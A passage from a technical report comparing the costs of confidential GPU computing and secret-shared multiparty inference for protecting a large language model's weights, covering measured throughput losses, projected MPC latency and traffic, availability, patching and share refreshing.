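| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3 8B, stock software, 16 to 64 requests at once | 34–39% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5 72B, adapted software, 1 to 32 requests at once | Under 1% lower throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229B), adapted software, 32 requests at once | About 3% lower throughput |
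| Yin and Wang | One B300 | Four models of 26 to 35 billion weights | 13.0–27.6% lower throughput |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5 397B, adapted software, 4 to 256 requests at once | 1.0–7.5% lower throughput |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s | Kimi K2.6, stock vLLM, 1 to 32 requests at once | 30–48% lower throughput |

Some of the headline figures need adjusting. Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% as a share of confidential throughput, which is the slower result. The gaps in the table are shares of normal throughput, as in the other studies. NVIDIA advertises 98% of normal performance, but the 14 loads in its own results average 96%. Yin and Wang ran most of their B300 tests once, as did Verma and Drean, so small differences between their figures mean little. Asad and Grunseid ran their eight-GPU test five times in each mode, in two separate sessions, and found gaps of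 2.8% and 3.6%.

### Traffic between the CPU and the GPU

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 and got 99.8% of normal speed in that mode. The GPU protects its memory by controlling access, without encrypting every byte, so it can keep the weights there and use them at almost full speed. The slowdown comes from messages that cross the boundary between protected areas.

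For every token, the CPU sends the GPU a series of short commands. Asad and Grunseid found that issuing one took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They ran a 9-billion-weight model on vLLM, which issued about 185 commands per step. The extra 12 microseconds per command added roughly 2.3 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. Throughput fell by a third, from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens per second.

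This delay is roughly fixed, so it causes a smaller proportional slowdown with a large model or a large batch, where each step takes longer. Software can also reduce the slowdown by recording a sequence of commands once and having the GPU replay it on a single instruction. In a synthetic test, recording the whole step cut the slowdown from 2.41 times to 1.04 times.

The CPU then has to read back the token the GPU produced. Normally it prepares the next step while this copy finishes in the background, but in confidential mode the CPU has to wait for the copy, which leaves the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid measured a drop in GPU utilisation from 74% to 57% with Qwen3 8B on SGLang, another serving program. Moving the copy to a separate CPU thread lets the main program continue. With this and related changes, a 72-billion-weight model lost less than 1% at ordinary loads, and the loss was 6.5% in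 the worst of ten combinations of prompt and answer length. NVIDIA used the same change in its tests, which helps explain its low figures.

Yin and Wang trace the loss on vLLM to something slightly different. In their profile, 1,138 small copies to the GPU each took 44 times as long as usual and accounted for nearly all of the slowdown. They ruled out the commands as the cause because issuing them one at a time slowed both modes equally. However, grouping some of the copies or reusing their memory hardly helped. What did help was to stop vLLM from overlapping one step with the next:

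| Qwen3.6 27B on one B300 | Steps overlap (default) | Steps run in turn |
|---|---|---|
| No confidential mode | 4,522 tokens per second | 4,153 tokens per second |
| Confidential mode | 3,550 tokens per second | 4,104 tokens per second |

When the steps ran one after another, confidential mode reduced throughput by only about 1%. The server's throughput was still 9% below the best unprotected result, because overlapping the steps raises throughput on ordinary hardware. The two teams disagree about whether commands or copies cause the slowdown, but both traced it to traffic between CPU and GPU and recovered most of the loss by changing software.

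The delay also matters more on faster GPUs, which finish the rest of the step sooner. The same software and model lost about 10% on Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the much faster B300. This may be why early results were encouraging. In *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024), an 8-billion-weight model lost 6.85% on an H100 when it handled one request at a time, and a 70-billion-weight model lost almost nothing.

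Wang and colleagues found losses of 15% and more on an H100 too, so GPU speed doesn't fully explain the slowdown. They didn't profile the traffic, so the cause is unclear. Their server used Intel's enclaves on Google's cloud, while the ETH Zurich team rented an AMD server from Microsoft. Wang and colleagues also found that Qwen3 30B reached its maximum throughput at 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with about 40 without it. An owner who tests only at light load could therefore buy too few GPUs. Wang and colleagues suggest starting with 15 to 25% extra capacity.

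The measured overhead also depends on the workload, and a light one can understate it. When Yin and Wang sent a B300 only 1.19 requests per second, throughput fell by 1.1%, because the link to the GPU was idle most of the time. Verma and Drean tested speculative decoding, in which the software predicts several tokens ahead and checks them together. This requires more exchanges between CPU and GPU, and it raised the overhead on one Blackwell GPU (the generation that includes the B200 and B300) from 21–26% to about 70%.

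A standard called TDISP should eventually remove the need for the bounce buffer by letting a GPU exchange data directly with an enclave's memory over an encrypted link. Intel and AMD are building support for it into their processors, but EnclaveX reports that Nvidia's confidential GPUs do not yet work with either company's version.

### Traffic between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has a second source of delay, because its GPUs have to exchange partial results in every layer and Blackwell GPUs encrypt these exchanges. Asad and Grunseid found that bulk copies between B200s lost 11 to 12% of their speed, while a small write took 14.5 microseconds instead of 3.7.

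Encryption may not be the main reason for the delay. Verma and Drean measured an extra 10 to 15 microseconds per exchange on Blackwell GPUs and 9 to 13 on the older Hopper GPUs, which don't encrypt the links between GPUs. They suspect that a fixed set-up step in Nvidia's firmware causes the delay. Blackwell's confidential mode also disables a feature that lets the network switch add up results from several GPUs, because the switch is outside the protected area.

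The loss depends on how much the GPUs have to communicate. They exchange more data when reading a long prompt than when generating each new token. On eight B200s, Asad and Grunseid measured a 14.4% loss for answers of 256 tokens and 1.1% for answers of 2,048. Using fewer GPUs also reduces the loss. MiniMax-M2.7 lost 1.5% on four GPUs, half as much as on eight, and produced 94% as many tokens per second.

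At one byte per weight, the 70-billion-weight model fits on a single B200 or B300, so its owner can avoid this overhead. The closest match in the table, a 72-billion-weight model, lost under 1% of its throughput with adapted software. If the owner used stock software and lost 39%, the worst single-GPU loss in the table, they would need 64% more GPUs to produce the same output.

### Running without a GPU

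An owner could also run the model in a CPU enclave to avoid depending on Nvidia. The ETH Zurich team tested Llama 2 7B on a single Intel processor. Compared with an unprotected machine, throughput was about 5 to 6% lower in SGX, which protects a single program, and 6 to 11% lower in TDX. Part of TDX's loss came from using a virtual machine, which reduced throughput by 2 to 5% even without protection.

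Larger models have higher overhead because they need the memory of more than one processor. TDX's overhead rose to 12–24% across two processors. The link between them encrypts all traffic, and TDX did not apply the team's settings for which processor's memory to use. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 took more than 200 milliseconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take over a minute and a half.

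CPU enclaves can still be cheaper for a small model with little traffic. At the cloud prices the team used in 2025, a confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a CPU enclave when it handled short requests one at a time. The difference disappeared at about 128 requests per batch.

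## What does secret-shared inference cost in latency and bandwidth?

Projections from published systems suggest that a 70-billion-weight model would take between two minutes and several hours to produce each token. The published tests used much smaller models, and some of the projections probably overstate the work for each new token. Calculations from the protocols suggest that a well-optimised system with all its enclaves in one data centre could produce a token in roughly a second. No one has demonstrated that speed, and it would still be tens of times slower than running the model in plaintext.

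### The largest models so far

Das and colleagues audited 62 papers on private inference with transformers, collected up to July 2026. For each system, they recorded the model, the security assumptions, any changes to the model and how the paper counted time. A language model then extracted the same facts without seeing their entries. The two sets of entries agreed on 70% of the fields. The team settled the disagreements by rechecking the papers and corrected 40 of the 992 fields as a result.

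The reported speeds are nearly impossible to compare. Of 1,891 pairs of systems, 395 ran compatible workloads, but only one of those pairs also matched on security, accuracy, network and accounting, because one team had deliberately reimplemented the other's system. Eleven papers count only the online phase, which leaves out preparing masks and keys. Better protocols contributed to the reported gains in 49 papers, but something else, such as the hardware or the model, always changed too.

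The largest model run under full cryptographic protection grew from 0.34 billion weights in 2022 to 7 billion in 2023, with PUMA, and 13 billion in 2024, with Sigma. It hasn't grown since, while ordinary models have passed a trillion weights. Das and colleagues left out two larger results. CryptoMoE ran a mixture-of-experts model with 16.4 billion weights, but each token uses only about 2.8 billion of them. FLUTE ran a 70-billion-weight model with only partial encryption.

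### Projections for 70 and 405 billion weights

To estimate what larger models would need, Das and colleagues gathered 256 measurements from 20 systems. If a paper reported several model sizes, they fitted a curve of the form

cost = a · P^β,

where P is the number of weights, β is the growth rate, and the cost can be time, traffic or key material. For Sigma's keys β is 0.72, so doubling the number of weights multiplies the key material by about 1.65. If a paper reported only one large model, they scaled that measurement with an assumed growth rate.

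| System | Time per token, 7–13B (published) | Time, 70B | Time, 405B | Traffic, 70B | Traffic, 405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma, online phase only | 23–38 seconds | 115 seconds | 384 seconds | 58 GB | 188 GB |
| PUMA | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours | 21 GB | 119 GB |
| BumbleBee | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours | 18 GB | 43 GB |
| NEXUS, average over a batch of 32 | 52 seconds | 7.6 minutes | 44 minutes | Not given | Not given |
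| NEXUS, one query | 28 minutes | 4 hours | 23 hours | Not given | Not given |

Sigma also needs new keys for every pass through the model. These keys take up 255 to 419 gigabytes at the model sizes Sigma has run, and a projected 1.4 terabytes for 70 billion weights and 4.9 terabytes for 405 billion. Sending 1.4 terabytes of keys over a 9.4-gigabit-per-second network takes about 20 minutes, ten times as long as the pass that uses them.

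An unprotected 70-billion-weight model takes tens of milliseconds per token, so the projected slowdown is between a thousandfold and a hundred-thousandfold. By these projections, a 500-token answer would take 16 hours with Sigma and more than nine days with PUMA. BumbleBee and NEXUS would probably be slower still if they had to keep the weights split.

The fitted curve works well for model sizes in the range that Sigma covered. When fitted only to Sigma's three smaller models, it predicted the 13-billion-weight model's time with an error of 7.7% and its traffic with an error of 2.5%. But 70 billion weights is about five times the size of the largest model in the data, and 405 billion is about 31 times. The curve doesn't account for limits that larger models may hit, such as a machine running out of memory.

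### Where do PUMA's 27 minutes go?

The PUMA projection starts from tests of Llama 7B that Dong and colleagues ran in 2023. They used three servers without GPUs, each with 128 processor threads and a terabyte of memory. The network carried 20 gigabits per second, with a round trip of 0.1 milliseconds.

| Prompt | Output | Time | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 tokens | 1 token | 122.0 seconds | 0.907 GB |
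| 8 tokens | 1 token | 200.5 seconds | 1.794 GB |
| 8 tokens | 2 tokens | 364.5 seconds | 3.857 GB |

The second output token added 164 seconds and 2.06 gigabytes. Das and colleagues take these as the per-token figures and multiply both by ten to estimate those for a model with 70 billion weights.

The servers must have spent nearly all of the 27 minutes on local work. Sending 21 gigabytes at 20 gigabits per second takes only 8.4 seconds. Waiting for messages also adds little, because a model with 32 layers needs thousands of rounds, and at 0.1 milliseconds per round, 1.6 million would fit in the original 164 seconds.

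That work should not have taken so long. The second token probably required about 190 billion multiplications on each server (three for each of 7 billion weights, over nine tokens). If each thread did a billion per second, 128 threads would finish in a second and a half. Dong and colleagues don't break the time down, so the rest could have gone to slow matrix code, memory traffic or packing data for the network. They had to change their software because its packing libraries couldn't handle pieces larger than two gigabytes. The 27 minutes therefore reflects the limits of a 2023 program for CPUs more than those of the method.

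The calculation assumes nine tokens because the program seems to have reprocessed the whole text, then nine tokens long, to produce the second output token. Lengthening the prompt from four tokens to eight added 0.22 gigabytes per token, and the second output token added about nine times as much. If the program had reused the stored keys and values, as ordinary inference does, that output token would have needed about 0.22 gigabytes and 20 seconds.

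The table may also overstate how fast PUMA's traffic grows with model size. It scales PUMA's traffic in proportion to the number of weights, but BumbleBee's with the square root, the rule Das and colleagues state for this kind of traffic. PUMA's other tests support slower growth. GPT-2 Large has about a ninth as many weights as Llama 7B but generated more traffic per prompt token, at 0.37 gigabytes. With reuse and square-root growth, the projection for 70 billion weights would fall from 21 gigabytes to 0.7 gigabytes.

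Sigma's figures probably cover many tokens too. Ma and colleagues measured 146 gigabytes of prepared material for Sigma's 64-token pass through a 7-billion-weight model, and the audit gives 255 gigabytes for a model of that size, so the audit's passes were probably longer than 64 tokens. Spread over 64 tokens, 58 gigabytes of traffic is 0.9 gigabytes per token, and 1.4 terabytes of keys is 22 gigabytes per token. A version that reused attention keys and values might need no more than that for each new token.

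Data movement is a serious bottleneck for Sigma but not for PUMA. Sending 58 gigabytes at 9.4 gigabits per second would take up to 49 of the projected 115 seconds. Gupta and colleagues say that network messages and copying keys from the CPU to the GPU dominate the time for private inference on GPUs, so they cut the copying by a factor of 1.8 compared with a direct port of their CPU protocols.

Confidential mode would slow the copying. At the speeds Yin and Wang measured on a B300, loading 1.4 terabytes would take 25 seconds normally. In confidential mode it would take 41 seconds with several processes and 124 seconds with one.

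### Newer protocols and a direct comparison

Ma and colleagues tested FuseFSS on BERT and GPT-style models, giving each party one RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell GPU. FuseFSS ran 1.24 to 1.50 times as fast as Sigma, sent 9 to 16% less data and needed 20 to 24% less key material. Even if the best of these gains held for a model with 70 billion weights, a pass would take 77 seconds and require 49 gigabytes of traffic and 1.1 terabytes of keys.

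BumbleBee also has a successor, described in *Breaking the Layer Barrier* (2025), that halves its traffic and, with GPUs, runs 1.8 times as fast. The largest models tested were BERT and the smallest GPT-2. The same speedup would cut BumbleBee's projected 2.3 hours per token to about 1.3 hours.

A maliciously secure system can be as fast as the semi-honest ones already in use. Cheng, Xia and colleagues (2025) report that theirs runs BERT and GPT-2 about as fast as BumbleBee and several other semi-honest systems, or faster, counting only the online phase. Their system still runs about four times as fast without its malicious-security checks, so an owner who needs those checks loses much of the speed gained from a better protocol.

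In *TRUCE*, Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) wanted to test language models on secret questions without showing the questions to the model's owner or the weights to the questions' owner. They ran Llama 2 7B on a next-word test with 5,153 samples in three ways. The first used an enclave on one server with an H100 GPU in confidential mode, and the second used the same setup without confidential mode. The third used MPC, running Sigma on two such servers connected at 24 gigabits per second.

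| Method | Time per sample | Traffic for the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GPU | 0.0530 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| GPU in confidential mode | 0.0535 seconds | 25.5 GB |
| MPC with Sigma | 12.27 seconds | 198,997 GB |

The enclave added 1% to inference time, and MPC took 229 times as long as the enclave. The gap in traffic is even larger, because the enclave receives the model and the questions once, while MPC sends an average of 39 gigabytes per question. Rajore and colleagues timed only ten samples of 100 tokens each. They didn't generate long answers, which would have required the two servers to run the layers again for each new token.

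None of these studies ran a large language model by MPC across GPU enclaves from different vendors, the design an owner would deploy. Rajore and colleagues mention confidential mode only for the enclave test, so their MPC servers apparently ran without it. Xu and colleagues found that enclaves added less than 18% overhead to MPC, but their enclaves ran on CPUs. The combined overhead of MPC and enclaves on GPUs is therefore unknown.

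### Exact arithmetic on GPUs

PUMA's local computation is slow enough to justify moving it to GPUs, but GPUs aren't built for its arithmetic. Their tensor cores, which are units that multiply matrices quickly, work on floating-point numbers or 8-bit integers, whereas shares are 64-bit integers. According to *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction*, PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, doesn't offer a matrix product for 64-bit integers on Nvidia GPUs.

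Converting the shares to floating-point numbers doesn't work, because floating-point arithmetic keeps a number's leading digits and drops the last ones, which secret sharing needs. Suppose the ring has 100 numbers and two shares are 87 and 93. Their product is 8,091, which is 91 in the ring. Rounding the product to two significant digits gives 8,100, which is 0 in the ring. A 64-bit floating-point number holds 53 binary digits, while the product of two shares can have 128. Ordinary inference tolerates small rounding errors, but an error in a share can turn the hidden value into a completely different number.

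The drug-screening team got exact results with a method from an earlier system called CryptGPU, which resembles long multiplication by hand:

1. Split each 64-bit number into four 16-bit digits, called limbs.
2. Multiply the limbs in pairs. Six of the 16 products are multiples of 2⁶⁴, so they vanish in the ring and the GPU can skip them.
3. Compute the other ten as ordinary floating-point matrix products. Each product of two limbs is below 2³², so the GPU can add up about two million of them before the total outgrows 53 bits.
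4. Shift the ten results into place and add them, keeping the last 64 bits.

The longest sum in the 70-billion-weight example has fewer than 30,000 terms, so multiplying 16-bit limbs in 64-bit floating point would work, but each exact matrix product needs ten floating-point products. With replicated shares, an enclave can group its three local products into two, which need 20 floating-point products in total. The GPU could instead use 8-bit limbs and its faster integer units, but each exact product then needs 36 limb products, or 72 with replicated shares. The program also has to split the weights into limbs as it runs, because storing every 16-bit limb as a 64-bit floating-point number would quadruple the memory the weights use.

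Function secret sharing is hard to run efficiently on GPUs because, to compare two numbers, a party must walk down a 63-level tree, finishing each level before starting the next. A GPU can save time only by doing thousands of comparisons in parallel. An initial implementation used standard PyTorch operations, which saved every intermediate result to the GPU's main memory. Rewriting the tree walk as a single GPU program that keeps those results close to the processor made the whole system 2.9 to 4.3 times as fast.

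### Minimum storage and traffic

The figures in this part are calculations for the 70-billion-weight example, not measurements. With replicated sharing, each enclave holds two 560-gigabyte shares, or 1.12 terabytes. The three enclaves together hold 3.36 terabytes, which is 48 times the 70 gigabytes that the plaintext model takes up at one byte per weight. Beaver's method also requires 1.12 terabytes in each of its two computing enclaves, because each needs the masked weights as well as its share of the mask.

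To generate a token, each enclave has to read all of its shares from memory. Nvidia's B300 GPU has up to 288 gigabytes of memory and reads about 8 terabytes per second. Each enclave would need at least four B300s to hold its shares, with almost no room to spare, and reading them would take 35 milliseconds. The three enclaves would need at least 12 GPUs in total, while with threshold release, the model can run on one.

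The enclaves have to exchange at least one number for every output of every weight matrix. The sizes below come from Meta's 70-billion-weight Llama models. In these models, keys and values are shorter than queries, and the feed-forward step uses two matrices to lengthen the vector.

| Matrix | Numbers produced per layer |
|---|---|
| Query | 8,192 |
| Key and value | 2,048 |
| Attention output | 8,192 |
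| Feed-forward, two lengthening matrices | 57,344 |
| Feed-forward, shortening matrix | 8,192 |
| Total | 83,968 |

Each enclave sends about 54 megabytes per token over 80 layers, at eight bytes per value. Sending this takes 21 milliseconds at 20 gigabits per second. Both figures are minimums because they leave out softmax, activation, normalisation, rescaling and the products inside attention.

PUMA's measurements give an idea of how much those add. For Llama 7B, the same count gives 11 megabytes per token, but PUMA measured 222 megabytes, about 20 times as much. At that ratio, the 70-billion-weight model would need 1.1 gigabytes of traffic per token, in line with the corrected projections for PUMA and Sigma. Sending it would take 0.44 seconds at 20 gigabits per second. If PUMA's figure is the total for all three servers, each enclave would send a third as much, in a third of the time.

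Malicious security could add much more traffic and latency. Its checks raised traffic nearly sevenfold in the GPT-2 test by Cheng and colleagues, and the same increase here would mean about 7.5 gigabytes and three seconds per token.

### How distance multiplies the delay

The time for a computation on shares has three parts:

time ≈ local computation + R·τ + S/B,

where R is the number of rounds, τ is the time a message takes to arrive, S is the amount of data and B is the bandwidth. A faster GPU shortens only the first part, and a faster connection only the last. The middle part depends mainly on how far apart the enclaves are.

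None of the studies reports the number of rounds for a model this large, so the table assumes a rough total of 50 to 150 per layer, or 4,000 to 12,000 per token. With 1,000 tokens of text, finding the largest attention score takes ten successive levels of pairwise comparisons. A conventional protocol needs about six rounds to compare two numbers and one more to select the larger, so the search takes about 70 rounds in every layer. With function secret sharing, the drug-screening system needs three rounds per level, which would reduce the search to 30. The other steps in each layer add dozens more.

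| Time for a message to arrive | Distance | Waiting per token | Waiting for a 500-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 milliseconds | Same data centre, as in PUMA's test | 0.2–0.6 seconds | 2–5 minutes |
| 0.5 milliseconds | Up to 100 km | 2–6 seconds | 17–50 minutes |
| 5 milliseconds | Up to 1,000 km | 20–60 seconds | 3–8 hours |
| 30 milliseconds | Up to 6,000 km | 2–6 minutes | 17–50 hours |

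The distances are limits set by the speed of light in glass fibre, about 200 kilometres per millisecond. Real networks are slower because cables take detours and equipment adds delays.

In a single data centre, without malicious security, the waiting, traffic and memory reads together take 0.4 to 1.1 seconds per token, so a 500-token answer would take three to nine minutes. This estimate excludes the time spent on exact arithmetic and any delays inside the enclaves. Issuing a command to a GPU takes about 12 microseconds longer in confidential mode, so even one command per round could add 0.14 seconds per token.

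Inference is therefore faster with all three enclaves in one building, but this weakens the protection against physical attacks. Putting them in nearby data centres run by different operators would be a compromise, though each token would take several seconds. Function secret sharing needs fewer rounds of communication, so distance matters less, but a dealer must deliver gigabytes of keys for every token.

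### What batching can and cannot recover

Enclaves can process many users' requests at once and send all the messages for a step together. A batch of 1,000 requests then needs no more rounds than one request, and the GPUs read the secret-shared weights from memory once for the whole batch. Tokens in a prompt can also share rounds, because they are all known at the start. Each token of an answer needs its own rounds, because it depends on the tokens before it.

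The drug-screening team measured the effect with a small model of 800,000 weights, two GPUs and a connection limited to one gigabit per second:

| Batch size | Computation per prediction | Communication per prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 56.9 ms | 10.6 ms | 67.8 ms |
| 64 | 12.0 ms | 8.9 ms | 20.9 ms |
| 1,024 | 0.9 ms | 8.6 ms | 9.5 ms |

Larger batches nearly eliminated the computation time per prediction, but communication time per prediction hardly changed beyond a batch size of 64. Each server has to send half a megabyte per prediction at any batch size, and sending it takes up most of the remaining time.

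In that test only the drug was secret, while the weights and the target protein were public. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* puts the traffic at 41.5 megabytes per server if all three are secret, which is 82 times as much. Much of the increase comes from hiding the protein, which adds over 400,000 comparisons. An owner who wants to hide both prompts and weights can't reduce traffic this way, because neither is public.

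Batching doesn't reduce the prepared material either, since every request needs its own. The dealer took 78 seconds to prepare the material for a batch of 512 predictions, or 0.15 seconds per prediction, while the servers used up each prediction's material in 0.01 seconds. At that speed, one dealer could supply only a fifteenth of what the servers could use.

For the 70-billion-weight model, traffic limits how many users the enclaves can serve. At 1.1 gigabytes per token, a 20-gigabit-per-second connection carries about two tokens per second for all users combined, and a 400-gigabit connection carries 45. If the enclaves could reach the minimum of 54 megabytes per token, the faster connection would carry about 930. By comparison, a single B300 in confidential mode produced 3,550 tokens per second in Yin and Wang's test of a 27-billion-weight model.

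Batching lowers the average time per token but doesn't shorten an individual user's wait. NEXUS averages 52 seconds per token in a batch of 32 because one encrypted block can hold numbers from many requests, but the whole batch still takes about 28 minutes, the same as a single request. At 70 billion weights, the projected average is 7.6 minutes per token, and each of the 32 users would wait about four hours for a token.

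## What happens when an enclave is patched, replaced or offline?

Threshold release handles interruptions better. The model can restart while one keyholder is offline, and once running it doesn't need the keyholders. Secret-shared inference stops whenever any of its three enclaves stops. A replacement enclave has to load over a terabyte of shares, while a new keyholder needs only about 32 bytes. But secret-shared inference recovers better from theft. If an attacker steals one enclave's shares, the enclaves can change all the shares so that the stolen ones become useless. Threshold release has no such remedy once an attacker has read the plaintext weights.

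### How much downtime does each design have?

Suppose each machine works 99% of the time and the machines fail independently. The chance that all three keyholders are up is 0.99³ = 0.9703, and the chance that exactly two are up is 3 × 0.99² × 0.01 = 0.0294, so at least two are up 99.97% of the time. Three MPC enclaves that must all take part in every token are available only 97.03% of the time.

| Arrangement | Available | Downtime per year |
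|---|---|---|
| Two of three keyholders, needed only at start-up | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |
| One inference enclave | 99.00% | 3.7 days |
| Two inference enclaves, each with the whole model | 99.99% | 53 minutes |
| Three MPC enclaves, one per vendor | 97.03% | 10.8 days |
| Six MPC enclaves, two per vendor | 99.97% | 2.6 hours |

The keyholders' downtime matters only if an inference enclave has to start during those 2.6 hours. The inference enclave itself is more likely to cause an outage. The owner can run any number of copies of it, since each can request the key in the same way, but every copy is another place that holds the weights in plaintext.

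Spare MPC enclaves carry less risk. If vendor A's spare holds the same two shares as A's main enclave, an attacker who breaks into both learns no more than by breaking into one. But each enclave needs at least four GPUs for the 70-billion-weight model, so three main enclaves and three spares would need at least 24. Users would also have to resend any request in progress when a spare took over, unless the spare had an up-to-date copy of the main enclave's shares of the attention keys and values.

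Signal's key-recovery system also relies on spare servers, because recovering a user's secret requires all three of its clouds. Connell, Fang and colleagues write in *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* that Signal puts security ahead of availability here. To limit outages, each cloud runs a cluster of servers with identical data, five per cloud in the system they tested. Users' phones also keep a copy of the secret, so a total failure would hurt only people who lost their phones at about the same time. A model owner who keeps a safe copy of the original weights has a similar backup.

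### Patching and replacing enclaves

According to Intel's *Platform Security Guidance*, operators can install some TDX fixes while the machine runs, if the hypervisor supports it. Otherwise they have to restart the machine. Some SGX fixes require the operator to shut down every enclave first, and others need a new BIOS from the server's manufacturer. An owner who uses three vendors has to follow three vendors' patch schedules. Under secret-shared inference, each restart stops the model unless a spare takes over.

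Keyholders can refuse to release shares to unpatched machines, but Intel's default settings delay this. When Intel discloses a flaw, it publishes new reference data that verifiers can use to check whether a machine has the fix. According to *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, a post by moderator Scott_R_Intel on Intel's customer forum, verifiers receive this data 12 months later unless they request it early. Intel disclosed a set of TDX flaws on 10 February 2026, and the fixes enter the default data on 10 February 2027. Until then, a keyholder that relies on the default can accept an unpatched machine. A keyholder for valuable weights should therefore request the early data, even though unpatched inference enclaves will then fail to restart.

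A restart also erases whatever an enclave held only in memory. Signal keeps its users' secrets there, so it installs a processor patch by adding servers on patched hardware one at a time, letting them copy the data, and shutting down the old ones. A server passes data only to another that runs exactly the same program, so when Signal changes the program, each user's app has to recover the secret from the old servers and store it on the new ones. Connell and colleagues allow 90 days for this, because new versions of the app take that long to reach everyone.

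For a model, the owner would take the place of the app. The owner could easily send new 32-byte shares to three keyholders, but uploading 1.12 terabytes to each of three MPC enclaves would take far longer. To avoid that upload, the old program could pass its shares to an approved new version. However, whoever approves new versions could approve one that exports the shares, so this power should also be split among several people.

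If only one enclave needs replacing, the others can supply what it lost. With replicated shares, A holds one of C's shares and B holds the other, so they can send both to C's replacement. At 20 gigabits per second, receiving 1.12 terabytes takes about seven and a half minutes.

With Shamir's scheme, the remaining keyholders can set up a new group without rebuilding the key. *Accountable Fine-grained Blockchain Rewriting in the Permissionless Setting* (2021) describes the usual method, called resharing. Each member of the old group splits its share into smaller shares and sends one to each member of the new group. Each new member combines these using the formula that would have rebuilt the key, and gets a share of the same key. The new group can have a different size and threshold.

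### Making stolen shares useless

An attacker can break two keyholders at different times, stealing a share from A in March, keeping it, and stealing one from B in October, after A has been repaired. To defend against this, *Proactive secret sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, 1995) proposed changing the shares regularly without changing the secret.

In the earlier example, the key was 11, the line was 11 + 5x mod 17, and A, B and C held 16, 4 and 9. To refresh these shares, the keyholders add a random line that passes through zero at x = 0:

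1. Each keyholder picks a random slope. Suppose A picks 4, B picks 9 and C picks 7.
2. Each sends every keyholder the height of its line at that keyholder's position. A's line has heights 4, 8 and 12.
3. Each adds everything it receives to its old share. The slopes add up to 20, which leaves 3, so A adds 3, B adds 6 and C adds 9.
4. They erase the old shares and everything they used to change them.

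The new shares are 2, 10 and 1. The formula for A and B gives 2·2 − 1·10 = −6, which is still 11 after adding 17. But A's old share and B's new one give 2·16 − 1·10 = 22, which is 5 after subtracting 17, so the attacker has to break two keyholders between one refresh and the next. *Pivot* (2026), which uses this method to protect a shared master key, notes that one honest keyholder's random contribution is enough to make the new shares unpredictable.

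A dishonest keyholder could ruin the key by adding a line that doesn't pass through zero. Real protocols therefore include checks, which are easy to get wrong. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) describes two types of attack on refresh schemes that use shares of zero. Using a protocol with a security proof is safer than adding these steps to an existing system.

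### What can an owner repair after a break?

Refreshing also works on weights that stay in shares. The weight 7 had replicated shares 17, 88 and 2, modulo 100. Suppose an attacker reads 17 and 88 from enclave A. The owner replaces A, and the enclaves add 30, 45 and 25 to the shares. These total 100, so the weight is unchanged modulo 100. The new shares are 47, 33 and 27. If the attacker later breaks B and reads 33 and 27, they still need 47, because using the old 17 gives 77 instead of 7. Without the refresh, the attacker would have had all three shares.

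The benefit can be large if the owner repairs each broken enclave quickly. In the earlier calculation, each vendor had a 0.1 chance per year of being broken, and the chance of losing a two-of-three secret-shared model was 0.028. Suppose the owner repairs every broken enclave and refreshes the shares by the end of each month. The attacker then needs to break two vendors in the same month. Each vendor's monthly chance of being broken is about 0.0087, so the chance of this happening during a year is roughly 12 × 3 × 0.0087² = 0.003. This assumes that the protocol has malicious security and that breaks are independent.

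Refreshing the shares doesn't help if the vendor can't fix the flaw, because the attacker can read the new shares too. The owner then has to stop using that vendor's hardware. Refreshing also doesn't help against someone who can break two vendors' enclaves on the same day.

Under threshold release, the same monthly refresh only lowers the yearly chance of theft from 0.109 to about 0.1. It protects the key shares, but breaking the inference enclave once is enough to steal the weights. Moving the model to another vendor's hardware prevents further theft but doesn't recover a stolen copy. Re-encrypting the weights under a new key doesn't help against an attacker who already has the old key and file. The owner can still protect the next model, which will have new weights and a new key.

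### TeeDAO

An administrator usually decides when to remove an enclave and moves its shares elsewhere, which makes the administrator a target for attackers. Xu and colleagues designed TeeDAO to replace that administrator with a committee of Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon CSV enclaves. The committee stores secrets as Shamir shares and can compute on them with maliciously secure MPC.

A committee has n = 3t + 1 enclaves, and an attacker may control at most t of them at any time. Rebuilding a secret takes t + 1 shares. The smallest committee (t = 1) has four enclaves, can tolerate the loss of one, and needs two shares to rebuild a secret. It can also compute with one enclave offline, because multiplying values held in Shamir shares takes 2t + 1 enclaves, which is three here. If each enclave is independently up 99% of the time, at least three are available 99.94% of the time.

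TeeDAO's enclaves regularly download the vendors' lists of vulnerable versions and check one another against them. They mark an enclave as revoked if its version is on a list, or as expired if it can't provide recent evidence. A leader then proposes removing it, and the other members check the evidence themselves and vote. After a removal, the remaining enclaves reshare the secrets, and users may have to retry their requests until this finishes. A removed enclave can apply to rejoin once its operator has patched it. The others send it contributions from which it computes a new share, without anyone rebuilding the secret. TeeDAO can't detect a flaw that the vendor hasn't disclosed, so it also refreshes shares periodically.

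TeeDAO's rule for mixing hardware limits how many enclaves of each type a committee may contain. Xu and colleagues don't give a formula, but their security proof needs the rule to stop one shared flaw from breaking more than t enclaves. The committees they tested don't meet that condition if a flaw affects every enclave of one type:

| Committee | SGX | CSV | TDX | Breaks tolerated (t) | Shares that rebuild a secret |
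|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four enclaves | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Seven enclaves | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |

In both cases, a flaw in TDX would expose enough shares to rebuild every secret. No other mix of the three types would solve this, because the committee needs 3t + 1 enclaves and three types with at most t enclaves each provide only 3t. An owner would need a fourth type, and two of the existing three, SGX and TDX, already come from the same company.

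### Why TeeDAO's speeds don't apply to a whole model

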